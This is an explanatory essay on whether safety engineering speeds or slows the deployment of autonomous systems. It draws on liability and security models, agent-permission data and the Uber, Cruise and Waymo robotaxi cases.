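# Does safety engineering speed or slow the deployment of autonomous systems?

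## What is the disagreement about?

Safety engineering is the work of finding how a system can cause harm, designing it to reduce that harm, and gathering evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, some factory robots, some medical devices, and the AI agents that companies now trust with refunds, bookings and code. Deployment means putting such a system to real use.

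Some people think safety engineering speeds up the deployment of autonomous systems, because passengers, insurers and regulators won't accept such a system until it is safe. Others think it mostly holds back systems that would already do more good than harm. The answer affects how much companies should spend on safety and how much proof governments should require before they allow a product to be released.

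### The two claims

Those who argue that safety engineering speeds deployment say it removes the reasons others have to block a system. Passengers can refuse to ride in a car, insurers can decline to cover it, and regulators can withhold a permit. Any one of them can stop a deployment that the engineers consider finished. Safety work also helps keep vehicles in service after launch, since one bad accident can take a whole fleet off the road.

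Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, describes safety in *Draft for comment* as a part of progress: cars, surgery and factories all became safer as they became better. A century ago drug makers did little or no testing. Today they run trials in several stages, and Crawford grants that these slow the rate at which new drugs reach consumers, but he still counts better testing as pharmaceutical progress. His argument supports the claim that safety is worth having. To show that safety also makes deployment faster, it would need to show that people use a kind of product more, or sooner, because they have learned to trust it. This claim about behaviour could easily be true of one industry and false of another. Some people accept it but dislike its consequences. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much of the work on making AI models behave as intended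 brings catastrophic capabilities closer.

The argument that safety engineering delays deployment starts from the harm that continues during the delay. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who points out that researchers end a medical trial early when the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. The surgeon thinks driverless cars have reached that point, in a country where more than 39,000 people died in crashes in a single year. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports an estimate that deploying cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

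Schneier contrasts the surgeon with a co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence*, who draws the opposite lesson from medicine, saying that a drug trial with this many deaths would surely have been stopped. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because trial monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths among untreated ones. They can learn little from a count of deaths alone, and the same is true for cars.

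A deeper version of the delay argument is about learning. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked what he called "trial without error". He thought people learn to make things safe mostly by using them and correcting their mistakes. If a product must be proven safe before its first trial, the trial never happens, so nobody gains the knowledge that would have made the product safe. Meanwhile, existing hazards that the product might have reduced continue to do harm. If Wildavsky is right, too much caution reduces safety as well as causing delay.

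Crawford largely agreed, but said that trial and error works only when people survive the error, and that the worse the possible outcome, the more analysis has to come first. Other readers debated this point using the example of nuclear power. One said that heavy regulation had slowed nuclear power but had also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Another replied that regulation had in effect halted nuclear power in the United States, depriving the country of cheap, clean electricity, and doubted that weapons would have spread much faster without it.

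Safety engineering can both slow and speed the deployment of the same product. A year of extra testing can delay the launch by a year and also double the number of people willing to ride.

### Speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine where safety enters the path from laboratory to society, which they split into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is building products from those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws to change. This can take decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the productivity gains from electricity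 were hard to find, and they came only once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around the production line.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is a major one in high-stakes uses. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods were nearly absent, and they think this is largely because testers can't anticipate everything a complex model will encounter in use.

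Developers of self-driving cars put them on the road, collect data, improve the software, and then drive in harder conditions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, improved through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself. The process took more than two decades for cars because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of the delay: developers have to wait for real-world data, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

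Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a safety failure is a tool from Epic Systems, which sells software to hospitals. The tool scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. A clinician decides what to do next, so the tool is not an autonomous system. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but MedCity News (2021) reported that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients. One cause was that the model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the fact that someone was already treating it.

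The history of Epic's sepsis prediction tool illustrates why testing matters, but it also suggests that weak evidence of safety does not reliably slow adoption. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the original tool as a penalised logistic regression, which is close to the simple kind of model that Narayanan and Kapoor say cautious institutions prefer. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it by the time outside researchers published their doubts. Epic released a more complex version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied, though staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis due in the next 12 hours. By August 2025 the new version was running in 731 hospitals, while more than 100 health care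 organisations still used the old one.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, makes a broader form of this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. In the American Medical Association's survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before.

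Those figures are now old, and later reports favour the forecasters somewhat. beSpacific's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals* reproduces an article by a pathologist who has lost count of the generative-AI products the hospital has offered its staff, none of them approved for medical use by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients are also using AI despite their concerns. Harvard GSAS's *Will Medical AI Do More Harm Than Good?* cites one survey in which nearly 80 per cent of respondents were somewhat or extremely concerned about AI medical advice, and another in which one American in three consults AI on medical matters. This is awkward for the view that distrust holds deployment back. However, a chatbot that gives advice leaves the last decision to a human, unlike a driverless car, so people's refusal to use the technology may well matter more for cars.

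Even if the speed limits are real, they don't settle the dispute, because both sides can cite them as evidence. Critics of safety work can object that a limit imposed for safety delays deployment. But the limit depends on how well engineers can test a system and contain its mistakes, so better safety engineering would raise it. For example, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that the industry lacks good tools for measuring whether an AI agent is reliable, and even a good definition of reliability. A company needs that measurement to know which jobs it can hand over to an agent, and without it has to guess or wait.

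### Making it safe, proving it, and complying

Much of the argument runs together three activities that cost different amounts and do different things.

Engineers make a system safer by adding measures such as a fail-safe, which puts a malfunctioning machine into a harmless state, or a circuit breaker, which stops operations when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The harm still expected after all such measures are in place is the residual risk. It is never zero, so someone has to decide whether it is low enough.

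Proving that a system is safe changes what other people know about it. This is usually done with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A system can be safe years before anyone can prove it. Suppose human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. If a driverless fleet is exactly that dangerous, the chance that it drives *n* hundred million miles without a death is e^(−n), which falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches 3. So the fleet needs about 300 million miles without a death before anyone can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper whose abstract Schneier reprints, puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken the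 test fleets of the time decades or even centuries.

What counts as proof of safety also depends on the measure used. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers who found fault with Epic's sepsis tool said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while his team used a definition it considered more useful to doctors. A company can therefore have honest evidence that its system is safe and still fail to persuade the people who have to rely on that system.

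Compliance means doing what a regulator requires. For instance, a regulator may have to approve a product before anyone can sell or use it. Good rules make companies reduce harm and inform people, but some rules only produce documents that do neither. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the worry about "runaway bureaucracy" in AI regulation credible.

People who say that safety slows deployment usually mean the work of proving a system is safe and complying with rules, while their opponents tend to mean building a machine that doesn't hurt people. A company could add a fail-safe in a month and then wait two years for permission to switch the machine on, but the fail-safe wouldn't be the reason for the two-year wait.

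### What counts as fast

"Speed" is just as ambiguous. It can mean how soon a system launches, how fast it grows afterward, or how much time it loses to suspensions by a regulator or the company itself. Safety engineering can speed deployment by one measure and slow it by another, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose firm A launches a robotaxi service today and adds 10 cars a month. Firm B spends another year on safety before launching, then adds 20 cars a month because cities and riders trust it more. Measured by launch date, A is a year ahead. After three years B has the bigger fleet, 480 cars to 360, but A has provided more service in total, 6,480 car-months to 5,760, because it started sooner. If A has a serious crash at the end of its first year, is suspended for the next 12 months, and then resumes with the same fleet and growth rate, its total drops to 2,880 car-months, half of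 B's.

So whether B's extra year of work sped up or slowed deployment depends on what we measure, when we measure it, and whether A has its crash. People who look only at launch dates will nearly always conclude that safety work causes delay, while those who look only at the companies still operating years later will tend to conclude that it speeds deployment.

### The missing comparison

The effect of safety work on deployment is hard to measure because no company can launch the same product twice, once with the safety work and once without. We can only compare different companies, and the careful ones differ from the careless ones in many other ways.

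Companies that put more into safety may also be richer, and money pays for cars, maps and lobbyists as well as testing. They may have better engineers, who would have built a more reliable product under any safety policy. Success can also come first, because a company with a large fleet has more revenue to spend on safety and more to lose from a crash. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars, find that market success went with safety, and say they think the link is causal. They may be right, but four companies are too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of caution from the effect of money or skill. These qualities may not be separable in principle. In Senate testimony published by Stanford CIS (2026), a witness called the trustworthiness of the company the best proxy for the safety of its vehicles. If so, safety is partly a trait of the whole organisation,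 and the same trait presumably helps it to hire well and get on with city officials.

When a product never launches, its engineers may have found a fatal flaw, or they may have dropped a good product because approval would have cost too much. Outsiders can't tell which happened, and the people a good product would have saved don't know who they are. The accelerating effect of safety work is also hard to observe, because the crashes it prevents, and the suspensions that would have followed, leave no trace.

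The best substitutes are cases where the rules changed while the product stayed the same, or where the same product faced different rules in different places. Such cases are uncommon and need careful interpretation, because governments often change their rules after an accident, and the accident alone can scare off customers.

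## How can safety work speed or slow deployment?

Safety work slows deployment when it takes time and money, or limits what a system can do and where it can go. It can speed deployment by winning over regulators, insurers and customers, by preventing suspensions, and by letting one person supervise more machines.

### What safety work costs

Testing takes time because evidence builds up only as the system runs. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, covers 5 million miles a year. At that rate, the 300-million-mile test described earlier would take 60 years. A fleet of 5,000 would need a little over a year, but the company would have to put all those cars on the road before it had proved them safe.

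*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies the general problem of learning how dangerous a product is. A company can learn by using the product more widely, which may do irreversible harm, or by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The paper proves that when a regulator doesn't know how a company learns, the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive cap on how fast the product may spread. Staged release, which opens a system to more users as evidence builds, works in much the same way.

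Safety work also uses money that could have bought more machines. With $20 million, a company can buy 200 cars at $100,000 each, or 160 if better sensors raise the price to $125,000. But crashes cost money too. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) models a maker that chooses its sensors once, weighing their price against the losses from all the crashes that follow.

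Some safety measures make the product itself worse. A car that brakes for every plastic bag is slow and unpleasant to ride in, and an AI agent that asks permission before each command keeps its user waiting. AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, time or money they give up to make a model behave as intended.

A company may also restrict a car's operating conditions, meaning the places, speeds and weather in which it may drive. If the restrictions rule out half the trips in a city, the company loses half its potential business there. But it has less to prove, since it needn't show that a car can handle snow if the car never drives in snow. Narrow operating conditions can therefore allow an earlier launch but slow later growth.

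### What safety work buys

A company can't run any cars in a city until it meets the regulator's standard for a permit. If it is just short of that standard, a little more safety work may be worth its entire business there. Once it has the permit, extra safety work gains it nothing from the regulator unless it wants to expand or is at risk of losing the permit.

Insurers charge for the claims they expect and add a margin when they know too little to predict them. Good test results can lower both. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the obstacles to self-driving cars, says that black boxes can help establish who is liable for an accident. It also warns that makers may hold back if they find their liability too threatening, and cites an argument that design standards, though they limit engineers' freedom, could encourage makers to invest by reducing that liability.

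The effect on customers is harder to predict. One version of the 2019 liability model assumes that the maker's market share falls as crash losses rise. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asking about 200 people which of their data an imaginary AI assistant could share. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need. In those questions 25.6 per cent of people never chose "always share", compared with 17.2 per cent in the ordinary questions. Part of that difference may only reflect the number of questions, since people had 5 chances to choose the option instead of 15. But 79 per cent told the assistant never to share something when it made unnecessary requests, compared with 68 per cent in the ordinary questions, even though they had fewer chances to do so.

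People have to notice a mistake before it can affect their trust. In one study, when participants wrongly believed that an assistant needed data, they agreed to share it 78 per cent of the time. Safety work that customers can't see may therefore do little to attract them, at least until a competitor has an accident.

Safer machines also need less supervision. If 100 remote operators can each watch 5 cars, the fleet can't grow beyond 500. If the cars become reliable enough for each operator to watch 20, the limit is 2,000. The need for supervision also limits AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic says constant requests slow programmers down and can lead them to approve things without paying attention. Its *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox, a software boundary that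 confines the agent to certain folders and approved internet servers but lets it work freely within them. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use.

### A year's head start

Safety work can also prevent the accidents that lead to suspension or closure. Whether this is worth a later launch depends on how likely those accidents are and how much damage they would do.

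The two robotaxi firms in the earlier example grew by a fixed number of cars a month. Suppose instead that each fleet doubles every year. Firm A launches 100 vehicles today, while firm B spends a year on safety before launching 100. Each year, A has a 25 per cent chance of an accident that closes it for good, and B has a 5 per cent chance. Closure is a real possibility, since General Motors ended its Cruise robotaxi business about a year after one serious crash.

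On average, A's fleet grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 a year, and B's by 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. After *t* years, A's expected fleet is 100 × 1.5^t and B's is 100 × 1.9^(t−1), so B overtakes A in year 3.

If an accident stops growth for only one year, A's yearly factor becomes (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) = 1.75, and B's becomes 1.95. B then does not overtake A until year 7.

| Years since A's launch | A, if accidents close the firm | B, if accidents close the firm | A, if accidents cost a year's growth | B, if accidents cost a year's growth |
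|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 175 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 190 | 306 | 195 |
| 3 | 338 | 361 | 536 | 380 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 2,476 | 2,872 | 2,820 |
| 7 | 1,709 | 4,705 | 5,027 | 5,498 |

These averages hide a wide spread. When accidents close the firm, A has a 42 per cent chance of running 800 vehicles after three years and a 58 per cent chance of running none. B has a 90 per cent chance of running 400. Someone who looked only at surviving firms would see that A had twice as many vehicles as B, and might conclude that caution had slowed B's deployment.

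The result also depends on how much risk the extra year removes. If A's yearly chance of closure were only 10 per cent, B's expected fleet wouldn't overtake A's until year 12, when both would exceed 100,000 vehicles. If B spent its year on paperwork that left its risk at 25 per cent, its expected fleet would always be a third smaller than A's. A year's delay also sets B back further when fleets grow quickly. If they grew by 20 per cent a year instead of doubling, B would be ahead on the day it launched, with 100 vehicles against an expected 90 for A.

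The example treats the two firms as unconnected. In practice, a crash by A might lead regulators to suspend B as well, and then B would gain less from its caution.

### When better AI gets used less

Firms A and B choose only when to launch. A company that uses AI agents also has to decide how widely to use them and how much to spend on protecting them. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that makes both choices together. The firm's profit is

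π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is how widely the firm deploys AI, on an open-ended scale, and d is what it spends on security. θ is how capable the AI is. μ is how ready the firm is to benefit from the AI, for example because it has already reorganised its work. λ is how much damage a security breach does, which depends on how well the firm has contained the AI, for instance by separating its databases.

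The benefit from using AI is (θ + μ)α. The cost of fitting it into the organisation is α²/2, which grows faster than deployment. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), which rises with deployment, because each new agent gives attackers another way in, and falls with security spending. A breach causes a loss of λαθ.

Suppose the firm has settled on some level of deployment. It should keep spending on security until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This happens when λα²θ/(α + d)² = 1, which gives d = α(√(λθ) − 1). (If λθ is 1 or less, security spending doesn't pay for itself and the firm spends nothing.) Each unit of deployment then brings √(λθ) in expected losses and √(λθ) − 1 in security costs. Putting these into the profit formula gives

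π = [θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)]α − α²/2

Profit is highest when α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), as long as that is positive.

For a firm with μ = 3 and λ = 4, the best level of deployment when θ is 1 is 1 + 3 + 1 − 2√4 = 1. If the AI improves so that θ is 2.25, the best level falls by three quarters, to 2.25 + 3 + 1 − 2√9 = 0.25. If the firm also improves its containment so that λ falls to 1, the best level rises to 3.25.

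Those numbers are exactly at the model's limit. Choi requires λ to be less than μ + 1 so that the firm always deploys some AI, and with μ = 3 and λ = 4, deployment would reach zero at θ = 4. But the effect doesn't depend on being at the limit, since deployment still falls from 2 to 1.25 with μ = 4.

Deployment falls because the benefit of AI rises linearly with capability, while the security burden rises with the square root of capability, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The burden grows faster than the benefit until θ equals λ. Beyond that point, deployment rises again as AI improves. If λ is 1 or less, deployment never falls.

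In this example, better containment raises the firm's total expected losses from 0.75 to about 4.9. It halves the expected loss per unit of deployment, from 3 to 1.5, but the firm deploys 13 times as much AI. The firm accepts the higher losses because its profit rises by much more.

Choi illustrates the model with IBM's figures for the cost of data breaches, setting λ = 1 at the worldwide average of $4.88 million. This makes λ 0.71 for retail, 1.25 for financial services and 2 for health care. When θ and μ are both 2, a firm with no security risk would choose a deployment level of 4, the retailer 2.62 and the health care firm 1. The retailer would upgrade from a system with θ = 0.5 to one with θ = 2, but the financial services firm and the health care firm would not. The effect can appear only when λ is above 1, so setting the average at 1 largely determines which industries show it. Choi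 doesn't claim that these numbers estimate real deployment.

The firm in the model also counts only its own losses. If a breach harms customers and partners too, the firm may use less AI than it would without attackers but still more than is good for everyone.

### Do more capable agents get more access?

Deployment falls in Choi's model because a breach does more damage when the AI's capability, θ, is higher. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to their data and systems before they have learned to control that access. If damage didn't depend on capability, the same improvement in the AI would raise deployment from 1 to 2.25 instead of cutting it to 0.25.

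Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22 per cent applied access controls consistently. But Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset measures whether better agents get more access than worse ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that capability wasn't the only cause. Users may have been learning to trust the agent, or giving it more ambitious work.

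Other figures from the same study fit Choi's assumption better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Among outside customers, a human was involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. If companies give better models harder tasks, those models will probably work with less supervision.

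But supervision and access are different. The sandbox reduced both, letting the agent do more without asking but reach less, which is the opposite of what Choi assumes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a way for companies to do this, in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs but doesn't settle the decision about what it may do.

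These arguments are about what companies could do, and the survey suggests most don't do it yet. Choi's result is therefore most plausible for firms with poor access controls and a lot to lose. For those firms, containment would help deployment more than a better model would.

### Who pays for the crash?

The law also affects whether safety work is profitable, because it determines who pays for an accident. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021), a University of Barcelona study, models how liability rules affect sales of self-driving cars. Under strict liability, whoever causes a crash pays for the damage, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Someone who buys a self-driving car no longer has to drive carefully, and the maker takes over any liability.

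To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose careful driving costs a person the equivalent of $300 a year in effort, and they still cause $200 of damage in an average year. A maker can operate a self-driving car with equal or greater care for $250 a year, and the car causes $100 of damage. Switching is worthwhile because it cuts the total cost from $500 to $350, but whether it happens depends on the rules.

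| Rule for human drivers | Rule for the maker | Most a driver would pay | Maker's cost | Maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | $500 | $350 | $150 |
| Negligence | Negligence | $300 | $250 | $50 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | $300 | $350 | No sale |
| Strict liability | Negligence | $500 | $250 | $250 |

If drivers face strict liability, they will pay up to $500 for the car to escape the effort and the damages. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers don't pay damages, so the car saves them only the effort, worth $300. A maker under strict liability then can't sell the car at a profit. De Chiara and colleagues note that American law tends towards this combination, since courts usually judge ordinary crashes by negligence but hold makers strictly liable for their products.

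Under the reverse combination, makers can sell too many cars. Suppose a worse car cost $400 to operate carefully and caused $250 of damage. Its total cost of $650 would be higher than a human driver's, but a maker that didn't have to pay for the damage could still sell it for up to $500.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that strict liability for both sides is best for adoption and investment in safety, at least while the technology is developing. If better engineering cuts the damage from $100 to $50, a strictly liable maker saves $50 per car, while under negligence the benefit goes to the people the car would have hit. The model assumes a single maker that sells cars to private drivers, so it fits robotaxi companies less well. In an extension of the model, owners drive too much because the maker pays for their crashes.

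Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about strict liability. In their model, a maker that also has no competitors improves safety over many years, chooses when to launch, and pays a fixed share of the damage from crashes. The larger that share, the later it launches and the more slowly its sales grow, and slow sales give it less reason to invest in safety early on. A larger share does make the cars safer in the long run, but the harshest rule that still allows a launch takes 20 years to produce the safest cars. When they fit the model to the American car market, the maker never develops the car if its share exceeds 29 per cent. They chose the investment costs so that such a threshold would exist, so the figure isn't a forecast.

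The two models differ partly in how much human drivers pay for the damage they cause. In the Barcelona model, drivers under strict liability bear the full cost, so selling them a self-driving car moves that cost to the maker. Dawid and Muehlheusser assume that drivers ignore part of the damage because they have too little insurance or money to pay for it. Making the maker pay then adds a cost that its customers didn't bear as drivers, and its cars have to compete with human drivers who still don't bear it.

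A liable company can also pass the cost on to others, as in a case described in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), where an AI supplier covers its liability by charging customers higher fees. But in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, even a maker with no liability invests in safety, because buyers who expect to pay for crashes will pay less for a dangerous car. A negligence rule or a minimum safety standard produces better results in the model than strict liability. Either one gives the maker a reason to invest early, and the maker no longer has to pay for every crash once its cars are safe enough.

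## Did the more cautious robotaxi companies grow faster?

Waymo carries far more passengers in driverless cars than any other robotaxi company in the United States. Uber and Cruise, two early rivals, each had a very bad crash and later left the business. These outcomes fit the claim that safety work speeds deployment. Tesla fits it less well, because it has published much less evidence than Waymo that its cars are safe, but its fleet is growing quickly.

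### Uber's crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The operator behind the wheel, who was there to take over if necessary, was watching a television show on a phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded its record of her movements each time the label changed, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before hard braking,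 so that the car wouldn't brake sharply at false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

The board also criticised how Uber ran the tests. A few months earlier the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and did little to check that the remaining person was watching the road. The unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing there, and the company stopped its tests everywhere for nine months. It never opened a driverless service. In December 2020 it agreed to exchange its self-driving unit for shares in Aurora, another self-driving developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. By then the pandemic had severely damaged Uber's ride business, and the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The crash clearly stopped Uber's testing for nine months, but it's harder to say how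 much it contributed to the sale more than two years later.

### What happened at Cruise

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016, and Cruise got much further than Uber. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021, ahead of Waymo there, and started charging for them in June 2022. In August 2023, before Cruise's worst accident, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then asked the company to halve its fleet.

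The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of the accident's aftermath, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, which makes sense after a minor bump. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its programming allowed it to go as far as 100 feet, but resistance on one wheel triggered a fault warning that stopped it early.

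The Nissan's driver fled, and the first news stories blamed the Cruise car. Cruise's leaders tried to correct those stories. They had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. At 12:53 a.m. they issued a press release that didn't mention the dragging because, according to Quinn Emanuel, they didn't yet know about it. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a chat that the Cruise car had moved again after the collision. By the time Cruise met officials later that morning, more than 100 of its employees had been told.

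Cruise planned to show officials the full 45-second video without describing what it showed. A bad internet connection probably kept people from seeing the video properly in its meetings with the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video without trouble that afternoon and asked about it, and NHTSA received a copy within hours. But Cruise never corrected its public statement, and its ten-day report to NHTSA still left out the dragging because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it.

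On October 16, DMV officials told Cruise they didn't believe they had seen the full video on October 3. On October 24 the DMV suspended the company's driverless permit, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, which had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016.

How much of this was due to bad engineering, a lack of candour, or cost? Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone meant to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution, since the firm was working for Cruise and GM and didn't interview the regulators, and Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The firm also didn't examine whether the cars were safe, although the DMV had given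 two grounds for the suspension: that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The dragging was an engineering failure that Cruise could repair, and within about a month it had recalled the software in 950 cars. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, the DMV might still have suspended the permit, but the argument would have been about a software fix. Because Cruise didn't, regulators also had to decide whether they could believe what the company told them, which a software update couldn't resolve.

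Cost probably explains GM's exit better than it explains the suspension. Cruise lost about $1.9 billion in 2022, before the accident, and GM said it was leaving because of the time and money needed to expand and because competition was growing. GM might have closed Cruise eventually anyway. But Cruise went 14 months without driverless fares while still paying its engineers, and Waymo extended its lead. The lost year helped cause Cruise's closure, whereas the earlier example of firms A and B treated a lost year and a closure as separate possibilities.

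### How Waymo decides that software is ready

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software, enters a very different area or introduces a new vehicle.

| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have worked through the ways that hardware, software and operations could cause harm, and reduced the risks above a set level |
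| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and how risky any failures are |
| Collision avoidance | How the car compares with a model of a sober, attentive human when another road user causes a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
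| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | How the car handles situations that could badly injure someone, and how often testers find new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it |
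| Risk management | Whether someone has reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" and is fixing it on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in the working fleet and suspend service if necessary |

Three groups inside the company take part in the decision. Each method of assessment has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the new software did. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets, which the company sets before the evaluation begins, and makes the final decision. No formula adds the twelve results together. A release seldom fails on one criterion alone, but Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked a release.

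The board also decides how to roll out a release. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the miles the fleet may drive, and allow fewer of those miles in cities where it is less sure of the car. Suppose a fleet drives 2.5 million miles a week and has one injury crash per million miles. A faulty update that tripled that rate would cause five extra injury crashes a week if every car had it, but one extra crash every four weeks if 5 per cent of the cars did. A company that can limit the damage in this way can release software with less certainty about how it will perform.

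Outsiders can't tell how strict Waymo's process is, because the company's paper *Safe to Deploy* gives no numerical targets and everyone who votes works for Waymo. The paper claims that no self-driving company had published this much detail before, which may be true, but a written process isn't unusual. Cruise had a safety management system too, and GM told investors that safety would be the "gating metric" for its expansion. The performance of Waymo's cars on the road is better evidence about its process.

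### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 the company estimates human drivers would have had. They had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 it estimates for human drivers.

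Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police reports in the areas where it operates, dividing the number of passenger vehicles involved in crashes by the miles that people drove there, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this last adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

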